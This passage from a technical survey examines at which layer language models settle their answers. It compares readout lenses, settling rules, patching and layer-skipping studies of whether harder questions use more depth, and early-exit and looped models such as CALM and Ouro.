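To test whether the model uses the centroids, Rana took questions that it had answered wrongly and changed the last position's state at one layer:

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}}),$$

where $c_{\text{given}}$ is the centroid of the wrong answer and $c_{\text{right}}$ that of the right one. Before the onset, this corrected 0% to 1% of the answers. At 90% of the way through the network, it corrected 97% in Llama-3.1-8B and 83% in the weakest of the four models. Random moves of the same length produced the right answer in 2% to 4% of cases.

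The late results are weaker evidence than the comparison around the onset. Centroids drift apart with depth, so a late move changes the state by almost half its length and, this close to the output, may simply write in the new answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, Rana scaled the moves to 17% of the state's length. These moves corrected 36% of 224 wrong answers at the onset layer and at most 2% at earlier layers. This is a sharp change in the causal sense of "settled", but the move still failed on almost two thirds of the questions at the onset layer. After the onset, moves succeeded more often at later layers, which suggests that the layer at which a move can change the answer also varies between questions.

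#### Near misses

One of Rana's results concerns single questions. Rana counts a wrong answer as a near miss if the model picks the right answer from a list of four options in at least three of the four orders tried. In Llama-3.1-8B, 60% of wrong answers were near misses. At the onset layer, the right answer's centroid was typically the closest or second closest to the state for near misses, and between fourth and eighth closest for other errors.

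Given one near miss and one other error chosen at random, this ranking identifies the near miss 75% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. Chance is 50%, and ranking by the model's confidence in its reply succeeds 49% to 66% of the time. The ranking of the right answer in the model's final output works about as well as the centroids, so the onset layer makes the information available earlier but doesn't add to it. Both rankings require knowing the right answer, so they are useful for studying errors but not for detecting them.

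### Early guesses

The readout defaults to "positive" on labelling tasks, and it similarly favours common tokens in ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues applied tuned lenses to four models as they continued passages from Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the", compared with about a third at the last layer. Roughly 80% of the common tokens guessed at the first layer differed from the final output, as did nearly all the rare ones.

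The fifth that survived may be defaults that happened to be right rather than early decisions. This complicates the finding that words such as "the" appear at around layer 5 and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. As a check, Gupta and colleagues stopped at an intermediate layer and compared the lens's top token there with the model's output. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. But the check uses the same lens, so it gives common words the same advantage. They also recorded the last time a word reaches the top, which excludes earlier appearances if the word loses the top rank and later regains it, but doesn't exclude a default that stays on top and happens to be right.

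Gupta and colleagues' results on facts depend on whether the model's answer is correct. Among correct answers, one-token answers first became the top prediction at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, while the first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25 in both. They infer that starting a longer answer is harder because the model has to anticipate the rest. Among wrong answers, longer ones did not need more layers than one-token ones.

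With multiple-choice questions, the lens showed two phases. In roughly the first half of the network, the valid options (A, B, C and D) rose to the top ranks together, and in the second half they changed order until one came first. Gupta and colleagues tested this by patching. They copied the last position's state from a prompt that asked whether a text was positive or negative into a multiple-choice prompt at the same layer. The model still answered with a letter after an early patch, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one.

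Patching doesn't depend on a lens, so it can be used to check the lens results. Gupta and colleagues defined the transition as the first layer at which all the top-ranked tokens are valid options. The average transition layer matched the patching results in three of the models but came too late in Llama3-8B. In that model, the top-ranked tokens often included three of the four letters and a lowercase version of the fourth, or "neutral" next to "positive". The model's output had apparently already narrowed to the right kind of answer, but one token kept the layer from meeting the definition.

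### How the readout changes the layer

Baldock and colleagues had also considered logistic regression, a probe that learns a boundary between the classes. On one of their networks, it could separate all the training images after the first convolution (the network's first processing step). Every training image would therefore have settled almost at once, and depth would not have indicated difficulty. The nearest-neighbour vote improved more slowly from layer to layer, until the classes formed separate clusters, which let it distinguish between images.

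The two common lenses, the tuned lens and the logit lens, can differ a little or a lot. *Darkness Visible* reports that in a 12-layer model, the tuned lens reached 30% accuracy at predicting the next token by layer 9, and the logit lens by layer 10. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the tuned lens showed the computation behind one completion, from "best" to "worst", six layers earlier than the logit lens, which showed it only at layers 9 to 11. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found no sign that the choice of lens significantly affected its layer-by-layer results for 100 yes-or-no questions, but it tried only one random seed and a few layers.

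A third kind of lens, the Jacobian lens, reads states using the model's gradients, and its results can differ from those of the other two. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) compared it with the logit lens on image patches that showed dogs or cats. The Jacobian lens could distinguish the two animals from the first layer. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50, and until about layer 45 it favoured "dog" even on patches that showed a cat. In a set of smaller models, however, the logit lens was stronger in late layers.

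The answer may therefore be present even when this method can't find it. Hu (2026) reports in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* that tokens settle in the later layers of most of the six open models tested. Hu used the logit lens, which may make tokens appear to settle later than they do.

Comparisons between prompts would still hold if changing the lens moved every prompt's prediction depth by the same number of layers, but it may not. A tuned lens applies the same correction to every prompt, and that correction may suit some prompts better than others. Part of the difference between two prompts' prediction depths would then come from the lens. One could check by computing every prompt's depth with both lenses and seeing whether the prompts keep their order.

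#### Rules for deciding when an answer has settled

The rule matters as much as the lens. Suppose the token that a 12-layer model finally produces has these ranks in the readout:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 40 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The token first reaches the top at layer 3, and its prediction depth is 10. *LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026) uses a third rule, which counts a token as settled at the first layer where its rank stays exactly the same for five layers in a row. By this rule, the token settles at layer 5, although another token ranks first there.

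With this rule, Rathi found a gap of 5.9 layers between the parts of speech that settled earliest and latest in Qwen3-0.6B, a 28-layer model. Rathi's averages exclude tokens that settled before layer 10, where the logit lens is unreliable, and count tokens that never settled as settling at the last layer. Both choices affect the gap, so it isn't comparable with the difference of about 15 layers that Gupta and colleagues found between nouns and words such as "the".

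Rathi also reports that when the correct next token rose sharply only in the last quarter of the network, the model was wrong 86.1% of the time. This isn't surprising, since a token that is still far down the list three quarters of the way through will often fail to reach the top. The pattern also can't serve as a warning sign for single predictions, because checking for it requires already knowing the correct token, not just the one the model produces. Rathi's uncertainty score has the same limitation, although it separates right from wrong predictions somewhat better than the model's final probability does (0.82 against 0.78, where 0.5 is chance).

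### Answers that change late

First appearance and prediction depth differ most when one answer appears and a later layer replaces it with another. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) deliberately produced such reversals. They gave 11 models classification tasks with up to 40 worked examples in the prompt, and in half of the comparison the examples had consistently wrong labels. They read the answer at each layer with the logit lens.

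In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with right and wrong examples. After a certain layer, it kept rising with right examples but fell with wrong ones. Halawi and colleagues call this the critical layer, defined as the layer where the gap between the two accuracy curves first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, the curves separated between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. This is strong agreement between datasets, but like Rana's onset, the critical layer is measured on pooled curves, so it doesn't show at which layer any one prompt went wrong.

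The accuracy figures put a lower limit on how many prompts the answer reversed on. With wrong examples, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 37.4% over 14 tasks. When Halawi and colleagues removed everything after layer 16, it averaged 47.7%. So on at least 10% of prompts, the readout had the right answer at layer 16 and the full model did not. With right examples, removing those layers lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. The effect was much weaker in GPT-NeoX, where accuracy with wrong examples rose from 45.2% to 46.1%, a difference smaller than the standard error.

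Late attention heads caused much of GPT-J's loss of accuracy. Removing only those heads raised accuracy to 47.6%, while removing only the late multilayer perceptrons raised it to 38.0%. This is consistent with late heads attending to the false labels and copying them.

Models often favour one label regardless of the input, so for tasks with two labels Halawi and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct label's probability was above its median for the whole dataset. This correction is sensible for an average, but whether a single prompt counts as right at layer 16 then depends partly on the other prompts.

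Late changes can also improve an answer. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) studied prompts on which the right answer loses ground in the middle of the network and recovers near the end. It scaled down what the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream, and reports that this confirmed those layers' causal role in the recovery. That test used pairs of nearly identical prompts with one-token answers. In another test, with everyday scenarios and freely written answers, the difference when the late layers' contribution was removed entirely was not statistically significant (50% against 36%, p = 0.24).

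*MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) found changes in both directions in models that take images as well as text. When the text contradicted the image, a model often followed the image in its middle layers and then switched to the text. Models also made this switch on questions they got right, so one can't repair the errors by always using the middle-layer answer. The paper marks a "stability onset" at the layer where the readout's uncertainty falls most, 25% to 40% of the way through the network, and looks for the switch after that layer. A readout can therefore become confident long before it shows the final answer.

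*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) found that a common kind of error in an audio model forms at about the same depth as correct answers and is never revised, so not every wrong answer is a late reversal. This agrees with the nearly identical curves of Kim and colleagues. Because an early mistake and a late reversal can end in the same wrong token, the layer-by-layer record is worth checking for a single wrong answer.

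### Choosing an option and naming its letter

Kim and colleagues, like Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, read answer letters at the last position of a multiple-choice prompt. To produce a letter, a model has to choose an option and identify its letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) tried to separate these two steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

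Their prompts list four options and end with "Answer: (". They trained probes to identify the winning option from the states at several tokens after the list. At the line break directly after the last option, before the word "Answer", the probes succeeded in the middle layers. At the tokens of "Answer: (", they succeeded only in late layers.

The probes could have been detecting either the option or its letter, because the first option was always A, the second B, and so on. Wong and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters, kept the options in order, and applied the same probes without retraining them. At the line break, the probes still identified the winning option's place in the list but failed to identify its new letter at any layer. Near the end of the prompt, the probes on the late layers no longer identified the place and instead identified the new letter almost perfectly. This suggests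 that the model chooses an option first and attaches the letter later.

Patching supports the second half of this account better than the first. Wong and colleagues replaced the part of the state that the probes use with the same part from another run. Doing this at the line break had almost no effect on the answer, while doing it at the final bracket had a large effect. So the probes can read the early signal, but the model may not use it. They also patched a single direction, which marks whether an option is correct, at the end of each option. In Llama this recovered 75% to 87% of the difference between the runs when they matched options by letter, and none of it when they matched them by content. Some information tied to the letters therefore seems to be present earlier than it would be if the model strictly chose an option first and then labelled it.

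These results change what we can infer from a letter readout. If the option is already fixed at an earlier token, a late prediction depth at the last position may only mean that the model retrieves the letter in a late layer. Two questions could have the same depth for different reasons, one because the option was hard to choose and the other because it was hard to match to its letter. Gupta and colleagues also saw a bias towards A in the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B, another default that can be mistaken for an early decision.

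It also helps to ask the same question several times with the letters shuffled and compare the prediction depths. If the depths vary a lot while the model keeps choosing the same option, much of the depth comes from the labelling.

Open questions have no answer letters, but a readout at the last position may still pick up preparation to output a particular word. Rana removed the directions that the output layer uses to write the 62 answers from every state, then rebuilt the centroids. Readability in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 94%, so the centroids contain more than a word's output direction. Rana notes that they could still represent preparation to output that word, stored in another form.

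## Experiments on whether harder questions use more layers

Kim and colleagues found that models settle wrong answers only slightly later than right ones, but errors are a rough guide to difficulty. In theory, harder questions should need more layers because, while a model computes one token, each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. To answer "Who was the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*?" step by step, a model has to identify Mary Shelley in one layer and her mother in a later one. A question with four such steps, or hops, should therefore take more layers than one with two.

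Three studies tested whether ordinary transformers use more layers on harder questions. Two found that models use about the same layers however hard the question is, and one found that some models use more when the question is harder. The studies defined difficulty differently and averaged over different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

### Skipping layers and erasing tokens

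Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They ran each prompt once normally and once with a layer $s$ skipped, so that it added nothing to the residual stream. They then compared what each later layer $\ell$ added in the two runs:

$$\text{effect of } s \text{ on } \ell = \frac{\lVert \Delta_\ell - \bar{\Delta}_\ell \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_\ell \rVert}.$$

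Here $\Delta_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ adds in the normal run and $\bar{\Delta}_\ell$ is what it adds when $s$ is missing. An effect of 0 means $\ell$ did not depend on $s$. Csordás and colleagues kept the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, because a late layer might matter only in rare, deep computations.

On ten school maths problems, skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed much of what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half changed the model's output about as much, but had little effect on the layers after it. The researchers then skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half then had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. They concluded that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token and does not compute intermediate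 results for later tokens to use. Unlike in the other models, the early layers of Qwen 3 32B hardly built on each other, and the model did not combine information from earlier tokens until about layer 40. The NeurIPS version of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* adds a third family of models, OLMo 2, and draws the same conclusions.

Another of their tests, residual erasure, works on individual prompts. It replaces one token's state at one layer with an average state, which contains no information about the prompt, and leaves the other tokens unchanged. If the output changes, later layers were still using that token's state. Repeating this at every layer shows how deep into the network the model uses each token, so the test measures settling in the causal sense.

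If a model solves a sum step by step, it should stop using the numbers for the first step at an earlier layer than the numbers for the last. In one arithmetic example, Llama 3.1 8B used the numbers for every step until about the middle of the network. The result was less clear for a two-hop question, though the second half of the network still contributed little. Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but they didn't use more layers for later steps either.

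### The depth score

To compare levels of difficulty, Csordás and colleagues reduced the effects to a single number, the depth score. They calculated each layer's importance $e_\ell$ as the average effect of skipping it on all later layers, measured only at later tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_{m=1}^{L} e_m}.$$

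Here are three invented cases for a four-layer model:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Depth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Question that relies more on late layers | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Question that relies twice as much on every layer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

For the easy question, the weighted sum is 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.0 and the importances add up to 1, so the score is 2.0. The last row has the same score because dividing by the sum of the importances removes the overall size of the effects. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) also uses the score and describes it as an expected layer index.

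Csordás and colleagues computed depth scores for 20 random questions at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and for each number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of factual questions with up to four hops. The score did not rise with difficulty on either dataset, in the Llama models or in Qwen 3.

This is good evidence against a large shift, but a small one could easily be missed with only 20 questions per level. If scores at the same level have a standard deviation of 3 layers, the difference between two levels has a standard error of $3\sqrt{2/20}$, or 0.95 layers, so a real shift of one layer would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 questions per level, the standard error would be 0.42 layers.

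The score also leaves out computation that affects only the current token. Suppose that, at the token that produces the answer, the model works on a hard question until layer 70 and on an easy one only until layer 50. Once the answer is in the text, later tokens can use it from there and may not need the states from those late layers. If they don't, the twenty extra layers would have no effect on later tokens, and the depth score would be the same for both questions.

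#### Training for deeper computation

Csordás and colleagues also asked whether the architecture or the training makes models use a fixed depth. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems. Some were ordinary transformers, and others were MoEUTs, which reuse the same layers several times for each token and can therefore apply what they learned in an early pass again in a later one.

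In four examples tested with residual erasure, the MoEUTs used more of their depth than the ordinary transformers, and how much they used seemed to depend more on the input. Training the models to predict only the answers, not the questions, increased the depth they used. On problems longer than those in training, it also raised MoEUT's accuracy from 36% to 63% and the ordinary transformer's from 41% to 48%. All the models trained from scratch, including the ordinary transformers, used more depth for later steps. Because the comparison relies on inspecting a few examples by eye, it suggests that reusing layers helps but can't measure how much.

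Csordás and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the same kind of arithmetic. The largest effects over 20 examples suggested that the later layers had become much more important. In individual examples, however, the change mostly affected the last one or two tokens before the answer, and the researchers considered it superficial. When the answer is a single token, the model produces it at those positions, so a study that looked only there might count the same change as adaptation.

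### Effective depth across models and tasks

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to 12 models from the Qwen2.5 family, in four sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each size came in a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a version that DeepSeek had trained to write out long reasoning. They define effective depth as the layer where a model switches from building up features to refining its prediction, and use three rules to find it.

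The cosine rule compares the direction of what each layer adds with that of the residual stream. A negative cosine similarity suggests that the layer is removing information, and a positive one suggests that it is strengthening what is already there. The rule picks the layer where the average similarity turns from negative to positive. The half-maximum rule uses KL divergence to measure how much the logit lens's probability distribution differs from the model's final one, and picks the layer where the divergence falls below half its highest value. The top-five rule picks the layer where the lens's five most likely tokens first overlap with the model's final five by more than 30%. All three rules use averaged curves, and the two lens rules give onset layers in the sense used here.

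Hu and colleagues compared HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday description, with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and AIME24, a high-school maths contest. These are their results for the instruction-tuned models, with layers numbered from 0 and the three tasks in that order:

| Model | Number of layers | Cosine rule | Half-maximum rule | Top-five rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
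| 1.5B | 28 | 16, 20, 19 | 21, 22, 23 | 23, 23, 23 |
| 7B | 28 | 17, 20, 18 | 25, 25, 25 | 26, 26, 26 |
| 14B | 48 | 27, 32, 30 | 40, 41, 42 | 45, 45, 45 |
| 32B | 64 | 43, 46, 43 | 60, 58, 58 | 61, 60, 60 |

Larger models have more layers before the switch, but it comes at a similar relative depth. On GSM8K, the cosine rule places it 75% of the way through the two smallest models and 73% of the way through the largest. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers.

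Training for long reasoning did not increase effective depth. Across the three rules and three tasks, the 14B reasoning model's effective depth was either the same as its base version's or at most one layer shallower. Hu and colleagues infer that reasoning models do better because they use more text, rather than computing more deeply at each token.

They conclude that effective depth is largely constant across levels of difficulty. A comparison of the two maths sets, which differ greatly in difficulty, supports this, at least for averaged curves. The cosine rule gives a later layer for the harder set in three of the 12 models, an earlier one in four and the same one in five. It gives a later layer for AIME24 than for HellaSwag in seven models and an earlier one in none, but those two tasks are less alike than the maths sets, because they also differ in subject and format.

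The rules are not very reliable. For the 1.5B reasoning model, the half-maximum rule gave layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 24 on AIME24 and layer 1 on GSM8K, presumably because one early dip in the curve is enough to satisfy the rule. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens rules are unstable.

### Family stories with one-word answers

Alicia Curth and three colleagues at Microsoft Research tried to control difficulty more closely. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, they gave models short family stories such as "Felix is Nora's son. Ida is Felix's daughter. Therefore, Ida is Nora's", where the next word should be "granddaughter". Each added sentence adds one hop. They generated 100 stories for every length from 2 to 10 hops, without irrelevant details. They allowed only 14 answers, each a single token, so the model has to produce its whole answer at one position.

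They applied the logit lens at that position in pretrained models of up to 14 billion parameters. In every model, family words became readable about two thirds of the way through the network. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for all story lengths. In four of the larger ones (Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

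Differences in accuracy can look like differences in timing, though. Suppose a model eventually gets 60% of short stories and 20% of long ones right, and in both groups the right answers appear evenly over layers 20 to 25. Accuracy then rises by 10 points per layer for short stories and 3.3 for long ones, so it passes 15% at layer 21 for short stories and layer 24 for long ones. In the four larger models, the total probability of the 14 family words also rose earlier for short stories. That measure does not depend on whether the model is right, so the difference in timing is probably not just an effect of accuracy. Measuring the prediction depth of every story would be a more direct test.

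#### Following one relationship through the network

Curth and colleagues also used patching to find out when models move information between tokens. They changed one relationship in a story, such as "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed too. They then put a state from the original story back into the changed one and measured how much of the original answer returned. If $g$ is the logit of the original answer minus that of the new answer,

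$$\text{recovery} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{changed}}}{g_{\text{original}} - g_{\text{changed}}}\right\}.$$

A patch at the changed word works only until later tokens have picked up the information, while a patch at the final token works only after the information has arrived there. In the layers between these two points, the model passes the information along and combines it.

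In longer stories, information left the changed word at earlier layers. It also reached the final token earlier on average, but not when the researchers repeated the test with more varied relationships. The models therefore seem to use more layers on longer stories by starting earlier rather than finishing later, and prediction depth would not detect an earlier start.

The main patching test used stories made up entirely of brothers and sisters, where an extra sibling usually leaves the answer unchanged, so more hops made the stories longer but not necessarily harder. Repeating the test with varied relationships helps, but stories with more hops still contain more text. Padding a two-hop story with irrelevant sentences to the length of a ten-hop one would show how much of the shift comes from length alone.

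#### Models trained on the stories

The evidence is clearer in models trained for the task. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either by adjusting all the weights (full fine-tuning) or with LoRA, which here made small changes to the attention weights only. With full fine-tuning, the right answers to longer stories appeared at later layers, especially in larger models. With LoRA, the right answers appeared at similar layers for all story lengths. However, patching showed that both kinds of model used more layers to combine information in longer stories.

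Full fine-tuning destroyed the models' general ability to predict text. The LoRA models mostly kept this ability, except for the smaller Pythias, and did better on stories of 11 to 15 hops, longer than any in training. Curth and colleagues suggest that ordinary language modelling reserves some layers for other work, such as assembling words from tokens in the early layers. A model that still has to predict general text may then have less room to adapt to one task. This fits the results of Csordás and colleagues for small models trained only on arithmetic, but is harder to reconcile with their fine-tuned Llama, whose depth hardly changed.

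### Why the studies disagree

| | Csordás and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Curth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of difficulty | Problem level or number of hops | Three different benchmarks | Number of hops in one kind of story |
| Measure of depth | Effect of each layer on later tokens | Switching point of an averaged curve | When the answer appears, and when information moves |
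| Averages over | Positions in the answer, later layers and questions | Answer tokens and questions | Questions only |

A benchmark may be difficult because it involves obscure facts, long calculations or unfamiliar wording, and not all of these require more steps in sequence. Even the number of hops in a question is an uncertain measure of how many sequential steps it requires. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied MQuAKE questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. They copied the model's internal states from each question into a different prompt that made the model describe in words what a state contained. If the model worked through the hops in order, the intermediate person or place should become readable before the final answer.

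Among questions where both were readable, the final answer became readable before the first intermediate step in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions. At the last token, the final answer first became readable at layer 10.1 on average for two-hop questions and 4.2 for four-hop ones. Some of the early readings may be coincidences, since the method can produce common countries and cities from uninformative states, but the order persisted after Liu and colleagues filtered out unlikely readings. If a model can partly guess the end of a chain without working through it, extra hops need not require extra layers, and the flat depth scores on MQuAKE are weaker evidence that models can't adapt.

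Token rarity is another measure of difficulty. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that logit-lens predictions settled in later layers for rare tokens than for common ones in every model it tested. The gap grew from 0.4 layers in Pythia-70M to 7 in Pythia-1.4B, and tuned lenses gave gaps of similar size. The delay may not reflect extra computation, however, because Gupta and colleagues found that early readouts are biased towards common tokens.

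#### Averaging over the tokens of an answer

An average over answer tokens can hide an effect at the token that matters. Suppose a model answers in 40 tokens, and 39 of them, such as "the" and "therefore", settle at layer 15. The token that gives the result settles at layer 20 on an easy question and layer 28 on a hard one. The average settling layer is 15.1 for the easy question and 15.3 for the hard one, so the eight-layer difference shrinks to 0.2. If the model writes 200 tokens on the hard question, the average falls to 15.07, slightly below the average for the easy one.

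Tokens in real answers settle at different depths. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared the logit lens prediction at each layer with the final output for every token a model wrote. In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, the two came close in fairly early layers for words such as "and" and "is", but only in deep layers for the answer and the tokens after "+" or "=". When the model repeated the answer, "13", it became readable at an earlier layer than the first time, presumably because the model could copy it.

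Written reasoning makes the problem worse, because a model can break a contest question into hundreds of small steps, each no harder than a step in a school question. The model could then use the same number of layers per token on both questions, even though it does far more total work on the contest question.

Averaging over tokens is probably not the whole explanation, though. When Curth and colleagues applied two of the earlier studies' measures to their own stories, the differences in pretrained models were small and inconsistent. In some middle and later layers, the update (what the layer adds) was slightly larger for longer stories when averaged over all tokens, but not at the final token alone. If averaging had hidden the effect, one would expect the opposite. The size of an update may be a poor measure of how far a model has progressed towards an answer.

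Other measures give similar results. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from several models and found that shallow layers mattered most when the measure was the likelihood of given answers, while middle and deep layers were essential when the models had to reason and generate text. Whether deep layers seem important therefore depends on the task and the measure as well as the model.

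The three studies suggest that pretrained transformers do not generally shift their whole computation to later layers when a question is harder, and long reasoning training does not seem to change that. In controlled tasks, some larger models do reach an answer several layers later on longer problems when measured at the deciding token, and training on the task can strengthen this effect. The studies do not rule out that models adapt their use of layers to difficulty, but none shows that a particular question's difficulty determines the layer at which its answer settles.

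### Variation among equally hard questions

Averaging by difficulty level can hide wide variation among questions at the same level. Suppose answers to easy questions settle at layer 20 on average and answers to hard ones at layer 22, with a standard deviation of 4 layers in each group. With enough questions, the difference between the averages would be easy to detect, but difficulty would account for only 6% of the variance in settling layers. If the layers are normally distributed, a randomly chosen hard question would settle later than a randomly chosen easy one 64% of the time, compared with 50% if difficulty made no difference.

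None of the three studies identifies the layer where each question's answer settles and compares the spread within a difficulty level with the difference between levels. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the spread matters, because questions with the same number of hops did not all follow the same order. Among four-hop questions, for example, the final answer came first in 70% of cases.

Sorting by depth instead of difficulty can also hide individual variation. Chen and colleagues calculated the share of tokens in each response that settled in roughly the last 15% of the layers, sorted the responses into five groups by this share, and correlated the groups' average shares with their accuracies. Responses with a higher share tended to be right more often, with an average correlation of 0.69 across 32 combinations of models and benchmarks. But a high correlation between group averages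 is possible even when the share says little about single responses. If the groups' average shares were evenly spaced and their accuracies were 50%, 52%, 54%, 56% and 58%, the correlation between the averages would be 1, while the correlation between a single response's group and its correctness would be only 0.06.

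## Models and methods that spend more computation on some inputs

An ordinary transformer runs every layer for every token, even if the answer could be read from a much earlier layer. Some systems stop earlier on some inputs than on others, either by skipping layers or by cutting short the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. This gives each input its own stopping point, which a dataset average doesn't provide. The stopping point also depends on the stopping rule, so it may not be where the answer settled.

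### Stopping at an early layer

Early exit is the oldest of these methods. After each layer, the model turns its current state into a prediction and computes a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the model outputs the prediction and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise it runs the next layer and checks again.

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) describes CALM, a method that lets a model skip its remaining layers once it is confident enough about the next token. The paper applies it to a small T5 model from Google that uses eight layers to write its output. CALM can measure confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. If the threshold is 0.8 and the gap is 0.05 after layer 1, 0.25 after layer 2 and 0.86 after layer 3, the model stops at layer 3. If a later token needs this token's state from layer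 4 or above, CALM uses a copy of the state from layer 3.

Schuster and colleagues also tried two other scores. One is the similarity between the states after two successive layers, and the other comes from a small classifier trained to predict whether the current top token will match the full model's. Here is the average number of layers per token for each score, with the same limit on how far the output may differ from the full model's:

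| Confidence score | News summaries | Translation | Questions about a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the top two tokens | 5.73 | 3.35 | 1.65 |
| Similarity of successive states | 8.00 | 7.68 | 2.00 |
| Trained classifier | 7.16 | 5.50 | 2.59 |

On translation, the average exit layer ranges from 3.35 to 7.68, even though the model and the texts are the same. The similarity score can't stop the model before layer 2, so its average exit layer of 2.00 on questions means that almost every token stopped there.

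CALM can also vary the threshold within a response, setting it higher at the start because an early mistake can affect all the text after it. With one setting that Schuster and colleagues describe, a base threshold of 0.8 becomes 0.82 for the first token and falls to about 0.72 at the maximum length. A token with a confidence score of 0.75 would therefore continue to the next layer at the start of a long response but exit at the end of it.

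CALM's early layers are probably easier to read than an ordinary model's, because Schuster and colleagues trained every layer to predict the next token. They also tested a version of the stopping rule that is given the full model's choice for each token and stops at the first layer that agrees with it. Summaries then needed an average of only 1.53 layers per token and were almost as good as the full model's. This average measures first appearance rather than prediction depth, so it may include early matches that happened by chance.

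#### What CALM guarantees

CALM comes with a statistical guarantee. Schuster and colleagues use a sample of prompts to choose a threshold for which

$$P\bigl(\mathbb{E}[D(Y_{\text{early}}, Y_{\text{full}})] \le \delta\bigr) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

Here $D$ measures how much the early-exit output differs from the full model's, from 0 to 1, and $\delta$ is the largest average difference that the user accepts. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.05, there is a 95% chance that the sample leads to a threshold that meets this limit. This does not mean that 95% of outputs will be acceptable.

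CALM chooses an exit layer for each token, but its guarantee covers only average quality over prompts like those in the sample. With $\delta = 0.1$, the guarantee holds if every output differs a little from the full model's. It also holds if nine outputs in ten are identical to the full model's and the tenth is completely different, even if the changed outputs all come from one kind of prompt.

### Looped models

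A looped model applies the same block of layers several times, so it can vary its depth by varying the number of passes, or loops. Csordás and colleagues trained a small looped model, MoEUT, on arithmetic. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced a larger one, Ouro, in versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Ouro makes up to four passes and has a trained exit gate.

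After loop $d$, the gate reads the token's state and gives a probability $\lambda_d$ of stopping there, provided that the token has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly loop $d$ is therefore

$$\pi(d) = \lambda_d \prod_{r<d} (1-\lambda_r),$$

and the last loop receives whatever probability remains. The token exits at the first loop where the running total of these probabilities reaches a threshold. Here is an invented token:

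| Loop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate's probability, $\lambda_d$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | |
| Probability of stopping here, $\pi(d)$ | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Running total | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

This token exits at loop 2 if the threshold is 0.5 and at loop 3 if it is 0.6. The user sets the threshold, so the exit loop depends only partly on the token.

#### Where Ouro's tokens stop

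An average of 2.5 loops per token could mean that half the tokens stop at loop 1 and half at loop 4, or that half stop at loop 2 and half at loop 3. The number of loops varies much more between tokens in the first case.

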